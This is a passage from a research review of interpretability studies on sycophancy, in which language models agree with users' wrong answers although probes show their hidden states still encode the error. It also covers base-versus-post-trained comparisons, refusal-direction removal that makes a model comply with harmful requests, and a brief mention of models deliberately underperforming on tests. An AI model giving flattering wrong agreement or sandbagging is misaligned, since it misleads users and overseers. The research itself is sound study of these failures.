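Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched earlier layers, using their 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered confidently when asked plainly. In their main condition, the user's message quotes three other language models arguing for the same wrong answer and adds that all three agree. This message lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764.

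Inserting the plain-question state at layers 10 to 12 had no measurable effect. Inserting it at layer 14 raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.289, or 38% of the gap, and at layer 16 by 0.668, or 87%. From layer 18 onwards, the patch closed 96.8% of the gap. The later layers could still attend to the panel's arguments but did not undo the restored answer, which is strong evidence against replacement in those layers.

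Almost all of the increase in the correct answer's probability came from patching attention outputs. At layer 17, patching only the attention output raised that probability by 0.547, while patching only the MLP output changed it by −0.012. This is consistent with the panel's verdict interfering with the answer, since only attention can carry the verdict to the final position. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern over the same layers.

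Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a linear probe on plain questions to identify the letter of the correct answer, then applied it unchanged to the pressured runs. At the final layer, its accuracy was 18.75%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the panel's statements appeared as the model's own earlier turns, accuracy fell to 1.5%. They interpret the below-chance scores as a sign that pressure replaces the correct answer with a wrong one rather than weakening the correct one.

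Those scores do not show that the correct answer has disappeared from the hidden states, because the probe may have learned to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer. The two were the same letter on the plain questions used for training. A probe that had learned the output would score below chance whenever most answers flip to wrong letters, even if the hidden states still contained the correct one. Mallen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing on prompts where the model's output differed from the correct answer.

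A further intervention suggests that reversing some of pressure's effects inside the model does little to restore the correct answer. On 50 questions, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 to reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their average values on plain questions. The probability of the panel's answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the lost probability went to the other two wrong options. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened produced most of the fall, while resetting only those it had strengthened lowered the probability of the panel's answer by 2.3 points. Pressure therefore seems to work mainly by suppressing features that are active during normal answering. However, the autoencoder reproduces hidden states imperfectly and may have damaged some of the information needed to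 recover the correct answer. Passing the states through it without resetting any features already lowered the probability of the panel's answer by 9.4 points.

The rates at which the model gave in need more caution than the patching results. Kumarappan and Mujoo applied a projection fitted on plain questions to the hidden state at layer 25, and counted a question as lost if the result was closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the correct one. By this measure, the model gave in to the panel on 75.75% of questions, compared with the 44% already mentioned for a single insistent user. These rates describe the model's internal state, not how often it wrote a wrong answer. All the main measurements also came from prompts ending in "The correct answer is (", which forces the model to choose a letter at once. When the researchers refitted the measure for prompts without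 this ending, it still counted as lost 8% of the questions on which all four members of a larger panel gave the right answer.

With a single user, the frozen probe was right 35.5% of the time, which is above chance. Therefore, only the panel results support the claim that pressure reverses the internal answer, and an ordinary conversation would not contain that kind of disagreement.

### How an opinion arrives before the answer

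Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the arrival of the user's opinion from the model's choice of an answer. They used MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in isolation but wrongly after a user stated an opinion. To rule out memorised answer letters, they kept only questions where the model still chose the correct content whenever they swapped the letters or texts of two options.

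Each question has three prompts. Suppose the correct answer is D, helium. In the plain prompt, the model answers D. In the opinion prompt, the user names B, hydrogen, and the model switches to B. The third prompt contains no opinion but swaps the labels B and D, so helium is now B and the model correctly answers B. A mechanism that selects letters should operate in both altered prompts, while one that carries an opinion should operate only in the opinion prompt.

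The researchers copied the final position's hidden state from the plain run into each altered run. They measured the share restored as in ordinary patching, but replaced the probability with the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the new one. When the answer labels were exchanged, the share stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. The answer letter therefore reaches the final position only around that layer, and a logit lens showed the same timing. When the prompt included a user's opinion, the share began to rise at about layer 12, before the logit lens showed any answer at the final position.

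Patching at layer 12 or soon after can remove a trace of the user's opinion, and the later layers then retrieve the correct answer as usual. The patch cannot supply the answer D itself, because the label test shows that the plain state does not yet contain it. In these cases, pressure seems to prevent the model from selecting the right answer by redirecting a step that happens in later layers.

Chen and colleagues traced the early signal to individual attention heads. Before layer 17, a head's importance in the opinion run correlated only weakly with its importance when the labels changed (0.26). After layer 17, the correlation was 0.85. Probes on the early heads could read the user's answer but not the correct one, while probes on the late heads could read whichever answer the model was about to give. Switching off a small set of early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left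 accuracy on plain questions nearly unchanged. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread across more heads.

These opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential were the same when the model wrote free-form answers to TriviaQA questions, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. For example, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

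A different mechanism appeared when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative. Only four of the top ten heads were the same. During the second turn, probes could decode the original correct answer from several heads specific to this kind of doubt, so Chen and colleagues concluded that these heads suppress it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a correct answer is replaced after it has formed. But the model had already written that answer in its first turn, so the heads may be reading it from the conversation and not from stored knowledge.

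### A signal that the user is wrong

An error signal could still exist elsewhere in the hidden states. Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models have one, based on tests of twelve models from five laboratories, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. In one task, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question, beginning "I believe the answer to", and asks "Am I correct?" In a separate task, which uses different facts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

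Pandey scored each attention head by how differently it writes to the final position when the claim is wrong and when it is right:

importance = ‖W(v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖

where v̄ is the head's average output over a set of prompts and W is the matrix that converts that output into a contribution to the hidden state. The smallest Gemma model, Gemma-2-2B, has 208 heads. Of the 15 most important in each task, 13 were the same, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

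Zeroing the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey infers that the heads help keep the model from agreeing with wrong users but are not needed for judging facts.

The result is hard to interpret because the silenced model might simply have become more likely to say yes. It would then agree with right and wrong users alike, and a true-or-false test with different wording would not reveal the change. The effect of silencing also varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong opinion before silencing, it lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. That model's accuracy on statements stayed at 50%, the same as guessing if half the statements were true, so it is weak evidence about whether the model's factual judgment survived. Chen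 and colleagues add that Pandey found these heads by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones, so the heads probably track truth rather than carry the user's opinion. This would explain why silencing them in Gemma increased sycophancy while silencing opinion heads reduced it.

Qwen3-8B also provides the best evidence that a model can encode a user's error and still agree. Pandey trained a probe to tell wrong user opinions from right ones and tested it on the true-or-false statements. The probe's AUC was 0.85, although the model had agreed with all the wrong opinions in the main evaluation. The AUC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, but that model usually resisted the user, so the probe could have learned from cases of disagreement. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC was only 0.61.

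Even in Qwen3-8B, the signal may still reach the output. In Gemma and Qwen, the shared direction favours words of denial at one end and words such as "yes" at the other. It might therefore measure a push towards "no" that reaches the output but is outweighed by a stronger push towards "yes", as happened in the smallest Qwen3 model on the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. Comparing the probe with the yes–no margin on Pandey's prompts would show whether the probe provides any information that the margin doesn't.

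Pandey looked for late override with a logit lens as well. At each layer, the measure took the average log-odds in trials where the model correctly disagreed with the user and subtracted the average in trials where it gave in:

| Model | Largest difference | Difference at the output | Excess of the largest over the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.49 | 89% |
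| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 (layer 80 of 80) | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the excess in the two smaller models as a sign that the middle of the network moves towards the right answer before later layers override it. But an excess can occur without an override. Suppose the average log-odds in a middle layer are +12 in trials where the model resists and −8 in trials where it gives in, a difference of 20. If the values at the output are +5 and −4, the difference is 9, and the excess is 122%. Yet the trials in which the model gave in favoured the wrong answer both in the middle layer and at the output. Demonstrating an override would require showing that those trials favoured the right answer in the middle layers.

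### How far the studies disagree

Three of the studies timed the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes it possible to compare their results directly.

| Experiment | Pressure | Method | Result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One user's opinion | Logit lens | Conditions separate at layers 16–19 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three models that agree | Logit lens | Wrong answer leads from layer 17 |
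| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three models that agree | Patching | Recovery climbs over layers 14–18 |
| Chen and colleagues | One user's opinion | Logit lens | Answer appears from layer 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | One user's opinion | Patching | Recovery begins at about layer 12 |

Wang and colleagues call the change late and Kumarappan and Mujoo place it in the middle, but both lenses put it a little past the halfway point of a 32-layer network. Patching detects an effect several layers earlier because it can pick up a trace of the user's opinion before a lens can translate it into an answer letter.

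Part of the remaining difference between the two patching results may arise because Kumarappan and Mujoo measured probabilities, while Chen and colleagues measured logits. If the right answer has a logit margin of 6 after a plain question and −6 under pressure, a patch that raises the margin to −3 recovers 25% of what was lost. But with only two candidate answers, the same patch raises the right answer's probability from 0.2% to 4.7%, which recovers less than 5% of the lost probability.

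Changes to the prompt have larger effects. Kumarappan and Mujoo showed Llama quotations from four models, three arguing for a wrong answer and one for the right one. Llama gave in on 12.75% of questions when the quotations appeared in the user's message, and on 60.25% when the same text appeared as its own earlier turns. When the user's message quoted three models that all argued for a wrong answer, Llama gave in on 75.75% of questions. Replacing one of them with a model that argued for the correct answer lowered the rate to 5.25%, a far larger change than differences between the layers could explain.

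Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with users who said "I believe" an average of 13.6 percentage points more often than with opinions attributed to someone else. They concluded that models ignore claims of expertise, because agreement hardly changed when users said they were beginners or experts. But in their third-person tests, Llama agreed with a beginner's opinion 23.9% of the time and an expert's 35.3%, which suggests that it can take expertise into account in some wordings.

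The outcome also depends on the subject. A single insistent user changed Llama's answer on 34% of biology questions but on 65.5% of science questions that required calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can check a stored fact more easily than an answer it would have to work out in several steps.

The order of the prompt affects where a correct answer might survive. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the question and its options before the panel's arguments. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the arguments cannot alter the hidden states at the option tokens. Any information those states contain about which option is correct is therefore the same under pressure, and all the damage Kumarappan and Mujoo measured occurred at positions after the options. A probe on the option tokens could find the correct answer even if the model never formed a preference for it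 at the final position. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first, so it could influence how the model processed the question.

Model size is a weaker explanation than the lens results suggest, because the three models Pandey compared also came from different families with different training. The excess in Pandey's measure fell from 127% at 2 billion parameters to zero at 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since a large network may carry the same signal along many routes. That would make a single point of override harder to find, but Pandey's comparison cannot distinguish an override spread across the network from no override at all.

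Prevention is therefore the best-supported explanation for what happens when a user directly states a wrong answer to a model of about 8 billion parameters. The main evidence is the patching results, which test what the later layers do without translating a middle layer into words. Replacement remains possible when the user expresses open-ended doubt, and in other settings such as the false examples used by Halawi and colleagues.

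### What base models show about the cause

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to post-training, because people reward answers they agree with. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation on base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. For each family, they kept questions on which both versions assigned the correct answer a probability above 0.8, then applied three forms of panel pressure. The base model gave in at least as often as its post-trained version in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

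Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest contrast. When the panel's statements appeared as the model's own turns, the base version gave in on 92.0% of questions and the post-trained version on 37.9%. When the panel was quoted in the user's message, both versions gave in on 4.8%. Both exceptions came from Mistral, whose base version still gave in on 58% of questions in one case and 96% in the other.

This is good evidence that post-training did not create the tendency to accept a panel's wrong answer. When three sources in ordinary text share a conclusion, the text that follows usually repeats it, so a base model can learn to do the same. But the comparison has two weaknesses as an explanation of why models agree with a user. It doesn't test a single user's opinion, where a learned tendency to please would be most likely to appear. The filter also sets a minimum confidence but doesn't make the two versions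 equally confident. If the base models were often just above 0.8 and the post-trained models close to 1, the base models' answers would have been easier to change for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues used a single user's opinion, and three of their models, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, are not labeled as instruct models. When the user also described a level of expertise in the first person, these three agreed with wrong opinions between 51% and 91% of the time. However, they gave the correct answer only 3% to 15% of the time, and the study did not limit its questions to ones the models knew the answers to, so the opinion may have had little knowledge to displace.

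Pandey found that heads for judging statements and heads for judging users overlap 10.5 times as much as expected by chance in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This suggests that the overlap predates alignment training, although the evidence comes from one small model. Pandey's other comparisons are about how later training changes a model's use of the signal.

According to Pandey, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but differ in their post-training. The earlier model agreed with wrong users 39% of the time and the later one 3.5%. The two task lists still shared most of their heads in both models, 57 of 72 in the earlier and 51 of 72 in the later. Pandey then removed the hidden-state direction that separates wrong user opinions from right ones, and agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the earlier model and 27 in the later one. The newer training may thus have reduced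 sycophancy partly by making the model act on a signal it already had.

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 preference pairs that rewarded correcting wrong users and agreeing with right ones. A comparison group received the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A sycophancy probe's AUC for identifying false statements barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

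Training can also increase sycophancy. Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B with direct preference optimization, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. The correlation between head importance in the two tasks was nearly identical, at 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr. Post-training raised sycophancy in one pair and lowered it in another, while the heads that respond to errors stayed largely the same. The base-model evidence suggests that alignment training doesn't create the tendency, but some forms of it can make the tendency considerably worse.

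## Comparing the base model with its post-trained version

When a probe finds the right answer in a post-trained model that gives a wrong one, the base model may have the same gap, so researchers have to measure both models in the same way to find out what post-training changed. Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models usually gave in to a panel at least as often as the post-trained versions, and the base version of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model already answered yes to nearly everything.

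### A gap in a model that nobody aligned

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that Pythia-1.4B, a base model, often answered wrongly even when a linear probe could decode the right answer from its activations. Each prompt pairs six names with six tasks, adds some distracting words and then asks for the task of one name. At the end of pretraining, the model answered 272 of 400 prompts wrongly. The probe identified the right task in 225 of these cases, or 83%, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six tasks. If a chat model had produced these figures, a researcher might easily have concluded that alignment training was suppressing the answers.

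Many reports of hidden knowledge lack a comparison with the base model. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2-Instruct, a family of post-trained models whose training data is public. They asked multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in the data they searched. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a probe on its hidden states scored 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has encoded these rare facts but fails to retrieve them. They did not run the probe on the base model, so the result cannot show whether post-training made retrieval worse.

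The two percentages also measure different things, and Ye and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The 54% is the share of the model's responses that were correct. The 84% is the average probability that the probe gave to correct answers, which does not show how much it gave to wrong ones. Comparing each measure between common and rare entities is more informative. The model's accuracy fell from 87% for common entities to 54% for rare ones, while the probe's score did not fall (82% and 84%). This supports the view that the model has trouble accessing its knowledge of rare entities, but does not show where that problem originated.

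### Giving both models a fair prompt

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of special tokens that mark who is speaking. Post-training teaches the model this format, but a base model may never have seen it. Each model can therefore look worse than it is when tested in the other's format, as Villuri and colleagues' post-trained model did when given the base model's prompt.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives both models the same plain text in its main tests. The text contains four worked examples, two true and two false, followed by a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and the words "This statement is:". Base and post-trained models can both continue this pattern with TRUE or FALSE, so neither needs a chat template.

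Giving both models the same plain-text prompts makes the comparison fair, but the post-trained model may go wrong only in its chat format. Testing each model in both formats is safer. In the invented results below, the gap is the probe's AUC minus the output margin's AUC.

| Model | Prompt | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain text with examples | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
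| Base | Chat template | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Post-trained | Plain text with examples | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Post-trained | Chat template | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

In the full table, post-training widened the gap only when the template was present. A researcher who tested each model only in its usual format would see the gap double from 0.12 to 0.25 and attribute the increase to post-training, without learning that it depends on the template. If the base model had also shown a gap of 0.25 with the template, the format alone could have explained the difference.

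Everything else should match too, including the questions, the answer words and the rule for choosing a layer. Researchers should also compare rankings instead of raw probabilities, because post-training changes a model's confidence. If it multiplied every logit by 1.5, a margin of 2 between two answers would become 3, and the leading answer's probability would rise from 88% to 95% with no change in the model's knowledge. Du and colleagues investigated whether such changes come from entropy neurons, which make the whole output distribution sharper or flatter without reordering the tokens. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so the difference in confidence must have another source.

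### Similar directions and probes that transfer

The easiest comparison is also the weakest. A researcher computes a difference-in-means direction for truth in each model and measures the angle between the two using their cosine similarity:

cos(t_base, t_post) = (t_base · t_post) / (‖t_base‖ ‖t_post‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even moderate similarity is unlikely to be chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues found high cosines between the truth directions of three versions: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the fully post-trained Instruct model. They also computed a refusal direction for each version by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.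 The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine with those of both post-trained versions.

A high cosine similarity doesn't show that either model uses the direction. It also doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, because a direction that tracked plausible wording could survive post-training equally well.

Transferring a probe is a stricter test, since the direction from one model has to classify the states of another. Du and colleagues built probes from five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. They also tested whether the direction affects the output, by adding it to hidden states or subtracting it to flip the model's verdict. To score a flip from false to true, they let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over the false statements and calculated

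effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If P rises from −0.60 to 0.84, for instance, the effect is 1.44/1.60, or 0.90. The table gives the researchers' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show the results of steering the Instruct model.

| Statements tested | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Effect of Instruct direction | Effect of base direction |
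|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the Instruct model, the base model's probe comes within four points of the Instruct model's own probe on every set, and the two probes' directions flip verdicts about equally well. On cities, the base model's probe does much better on the Instruct model than on the base model. Post-training may therefore have moved true and false statements further apart along a direction that already existed.

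Results were similar for Mistral-7B and its Instruct version. Du and colleagues left out a fine-tuned Mistral model because performance on it was at chance. This omission is unfortunate, since a surviving truth direction would be most interesting in a post-trained model that fails on simple facts.

The results for refusal were different. The researchers removed a refusal direction from the Instruct model's states to try to stop it from refusing harmful requests, and added the direction to try to make it refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused.

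| Direction used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affects the Instruct model. But when Du and colleagues added it to the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, that model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 85%. The base model itself refused just 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly reflect the subject of a request rather than a decision to refuse it. Conversely, earlier research by Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, found that a refusal direction from an Instruct model can make a base model refuse.

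The two sets of results suggest that post-training can teach a model a new way to decline while barely changing how it distinguishes true statements from false ones. The model's hidden states could then still encode an answer it refuses to give, a possibility that Shrivastava and Holtzman test directly.

### Copying hidden states between the models

To find where each model retrieves a fact, Du and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran the false statement many times, each time replacing the hidden state at one layer l and token position i with its counterpart from the true statement, and recorded

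M(i, l) = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high value means that replacing the state pushes the verdict towards TRUE. In both base and post-trained models, the positions that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token.

The researchers averaged M over all pairs in a dataset and compared the resulting maps. The correlation between the maps of base Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 across seven datasets. One of the seven consisted of facts taken from the fine-tuning data, so the maps were also similar for facts that post-training covered. For base Mistral-7B and its Instruct version, the range was 0.984 to 0.999.

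These correlations are strong evidence about location but weak evidence about strength, because Du and colleagues rescaled each map before comparing them. They divided each map's range into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and gave the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. If every value in the post-trained model were half as large as in the base model, the two processed maps would be identical. Maps with a high correlation can also have sizeable local differences. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the correlation was 0.981, yet the maps differed by 0.5 at one of the subject or object tokens.

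A bias in the output can also make the method fail. On negated Spanish translations, a fine-tuned Mistral model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% even for false statements. Nearly any patch then seemed to produce the right verdict, and the correlation with the base model fell to −0.08. Because the test had stopped working, this low correlation is not evidence that the two models store the facts in different places.

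The maps could match even if the two models represented a fact differently at the same location, so Du and colleagues copied states from one model into the other. In forward patching, a state from the base model replaces the corresponding state in the post-trained model. Backward patching does the reverse. Such a swap makes sense because the models have the same architecture and the post-trained one started from the base model's weights.

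Forward patching almost always shifted the verdict as a native patch would, but backward patching often failed to. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use. The failures may have a simpler cause, though, because a state can carry the same fact in a form that the base model's later layers misread. For example, post-training might change the size of the states as well as their content.

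The forward result is evidence against late override for these statements. If post-training had made later layers routinely suppress correct answers, a base model's state would have lost its effect once those layers processed it, and it did not. But nobody was pressing the model to answer wrongly, so post-training might still add such a mechanism for insistent users or forbidden subjects.

### Where preference training has its effect

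Cross-model patching can also locate a difference in behaviour. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched states from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model using 80 pairs of responses, each consisting of one that human raters preferred and one that they rejected. The measure was

Δ = log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt)

Patching raised Δ most in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, and had little effect in the early and late layers. Chaudhury also copied only the four largest components of variation among the tuned model's states, and these reproduced nearly the whole effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a small part of the middle layers.

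The small effect in late layers is puzzling. Copying the complete state at the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. If that barely changes Δ, the tuned model's preference for the better responses on these 80 pairs can be little stronger than the base model's. Part of the middle-layer effect may then come from combining the tuned model's states with base-model layers that were not trained with them.

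Other details weaken the evidence. A regression meant to confirm the location gave layer 8 the only non-zero coefficient, but it was negative, so a larger difference between the models' states at that layer went with a smaller gain in Δ. The paper gives the share of variance in the four components as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. It also describes the tuned model as trained with supervised fine-tuning in the text but with direct preference optimization in a figure. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis from one small pair of models. Even if it holds, it concerns which style of response a model favours, not which facts it can recall.

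### Feature dictionaries shared by two models

Probes and patches test a difference that the researcher already has in mind. A crosscoder can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. For each input x, it calculates a single strength fⱼ(x) for every feature j, then reconstructs the hidden states of both models from those strengths:

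h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_base,ⱼ + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_chat,ⱼ + b_chat

Each feature thus has two directions, d_base and d_chat. If post-training introduced a feature, the base model should not use it, so its d_base should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore call a feature chat-only when its d_base is very short compared with its d_chat.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this inference on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 apparently chat-only features at the middle layer. Most turned out to be present in the base model too. The errors came from the penalty that keeps the number of active features small, which for each feature is proportional to

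fⱼ(x) (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

This penalty can create false chat-only features in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, and accurate reconstruction needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. A crosscoder that minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times each length shrinks these lengths to 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 40% of the strength.

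The second is splitting, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature instead of one shared feature. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2, and so does a split pair whose features each have one direction of length 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions were identical.

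To detect both problems, they found the multiple of each chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's states and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's states. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

They then trained a second crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly, by keeping only the strongest ones in each batch of inputs. This removes the reward for shortening a direction. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the pair would take up two of the limited places instead of one. Nearly all of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

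The remaining features had clear themes. Several responded to different grounds for refusal, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks that stereotype a group. One responded to questions about the model's own experiences, and another to false statements by the user. This last feature resembles the error signal that Pandey found in sycophantic models. But a crosscoder cannot distinguish between a feature that post-training created and an existing feature that now responds to different inputs, so this result does not show that the base model lacked the signal.

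To test whether the features influence behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's hidden state, fed the result into the chat model's later layers and compared the predictions with the unaltered chat model's. Using all features closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses. Of the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start and the bottom half only 6%. The dictionary is far from complete, however. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's state that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did.

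About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens. Copying the chat model's states at those tokens alone brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half of the features did. Du and colleagues found their high similarity on plain-text prompts, which contain no template and so leave out the tokens where much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour seems to arise.

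### The same facts with different access

Du and colleagues' evidence supports the view that facts largely survive post-training. Probes trained on the base model still separate true from false statements in the post-trained model, and hidden states from the base model still produce the right verdict when inserted into it. However, the model only has to label short statements TRUE or FALSE after four examples, and some of these statements, such as whether 78 is larger than 73, hardly count as stored facts. Recognising a true statement is also easier than recalling an answer, so a model could pass all these tests and still fail to name an inventor's country when a user asks.

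A model's access to its knowledge can change substantially during post-training. Ravulapalli and Chadha applied their name-and-task test to OLMo-2-7B as a base model and after each stage of post-training. The model failed on 194 of 400 prompts before post-training, 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after direct preference optimization, and 48 after reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

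If the probe's accuracy was measured on the same 400 prompts, the gap between probe and output accuracy was about 27 points in the base model and 10 after supervised fine-tuning. Post-training therefore made the information easier for the probe to read and improved the model's use of it even more. A researcher who examined only the final model might have blamed post-training for the remaining gap, even though post-training had removed most of the original one. However, the answers in this test come from the prompt, so the result may not extend to facts learned in pretraining. The raw data are also not public.

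Reinforcement learning on code had the opposite effect in a related model, Olmo-3-7B. With ten pairs in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. A probe fitted on the base model and left unchanged fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while a probe refitted at each step fell only to 79%. About half of the unchanged probe's drop therefore came from its growing mismatch with the model, so a failed transfer should count as evidence of forgetting only if a new probe also fails.

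Post-training can also change how reliably a model produces an answer it could already reach. Ye and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models maths problems that were not in their training data. The version with only supervised fine-tuning solved 76% of them on one attempt, and the final version solved 88%. With eight attempts, both solved about 96%. Ye and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, but the final version had also undergone preference optimization, which may have contributed.

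Most of these changes made answers easier to obtain, the opposite of what the idea of hidden knowledge in aligned models would suggest. Answers may still have become harder to obtain on particular subjects or under user pressure. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that post-training causes part of the gap they measured on recalled facts. To test this, researchers could put the same questions to the base versions of the three models in that study, using worked examples in place of a template, and recalculate K for the probe and the output scores. If the gap were just as wide before post-training, alignment could not be its cause.

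## Reading answers that training taught the model to refuse or falsify

Researchers usually have to guess why a model answers an ordinary question wrongly, but the cause is clearer when developers have deliberately trained the model to refuse certain questions or answer them falsely. Du and colleagues found that post-training hardly changes how a model separates true statements from false ones, so its hidden states could still contain answers it has learned to withhold. Researchers have looked for such answers in models that refuse questions, censor political topics, stay neutral on partisan issues or deliberately underperform on tests.

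### Predicting numbers the model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman studied the chat models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Yi-6B-Chat. They asked for numbers such as an average IQ, a divorce rate or a height for 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The models refused 63% of the time on average, so the researchers took the labels for their probes from runs that bypassed refusal. The probes read hidden states from a neutral sentence about each entity, which gives no hint of the attribute.

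For occupations, the predictions for the larger Gemma model correlated with its answers at around 0.7 on most attributes and above 0.9 on some. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half the variance in the answers. The two smaller models did markedly worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Results were best on average for countries, with correlations above 0.8 for average IQ, and worst for political leaders and invented people.

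When asked about an occupation, the larger Gemma model refused to estimate the average IQ 80% of the time, but it refused to give the share of women only 10% of the time and never refused to give the yearly income. A high correlation on an attribute that the model discusses freely shows nothing about knowledge it refuses to give.

To test whether the information predates post-training, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained other probes on the base models' hidden states and direct answers, then applied them to the chat models. On many attributes, especially for countries, these probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models, so the associations survived post-training in some subjects. They often failed for political leaders and invented people, where the probes trained on the chat models had also tended to do badly.

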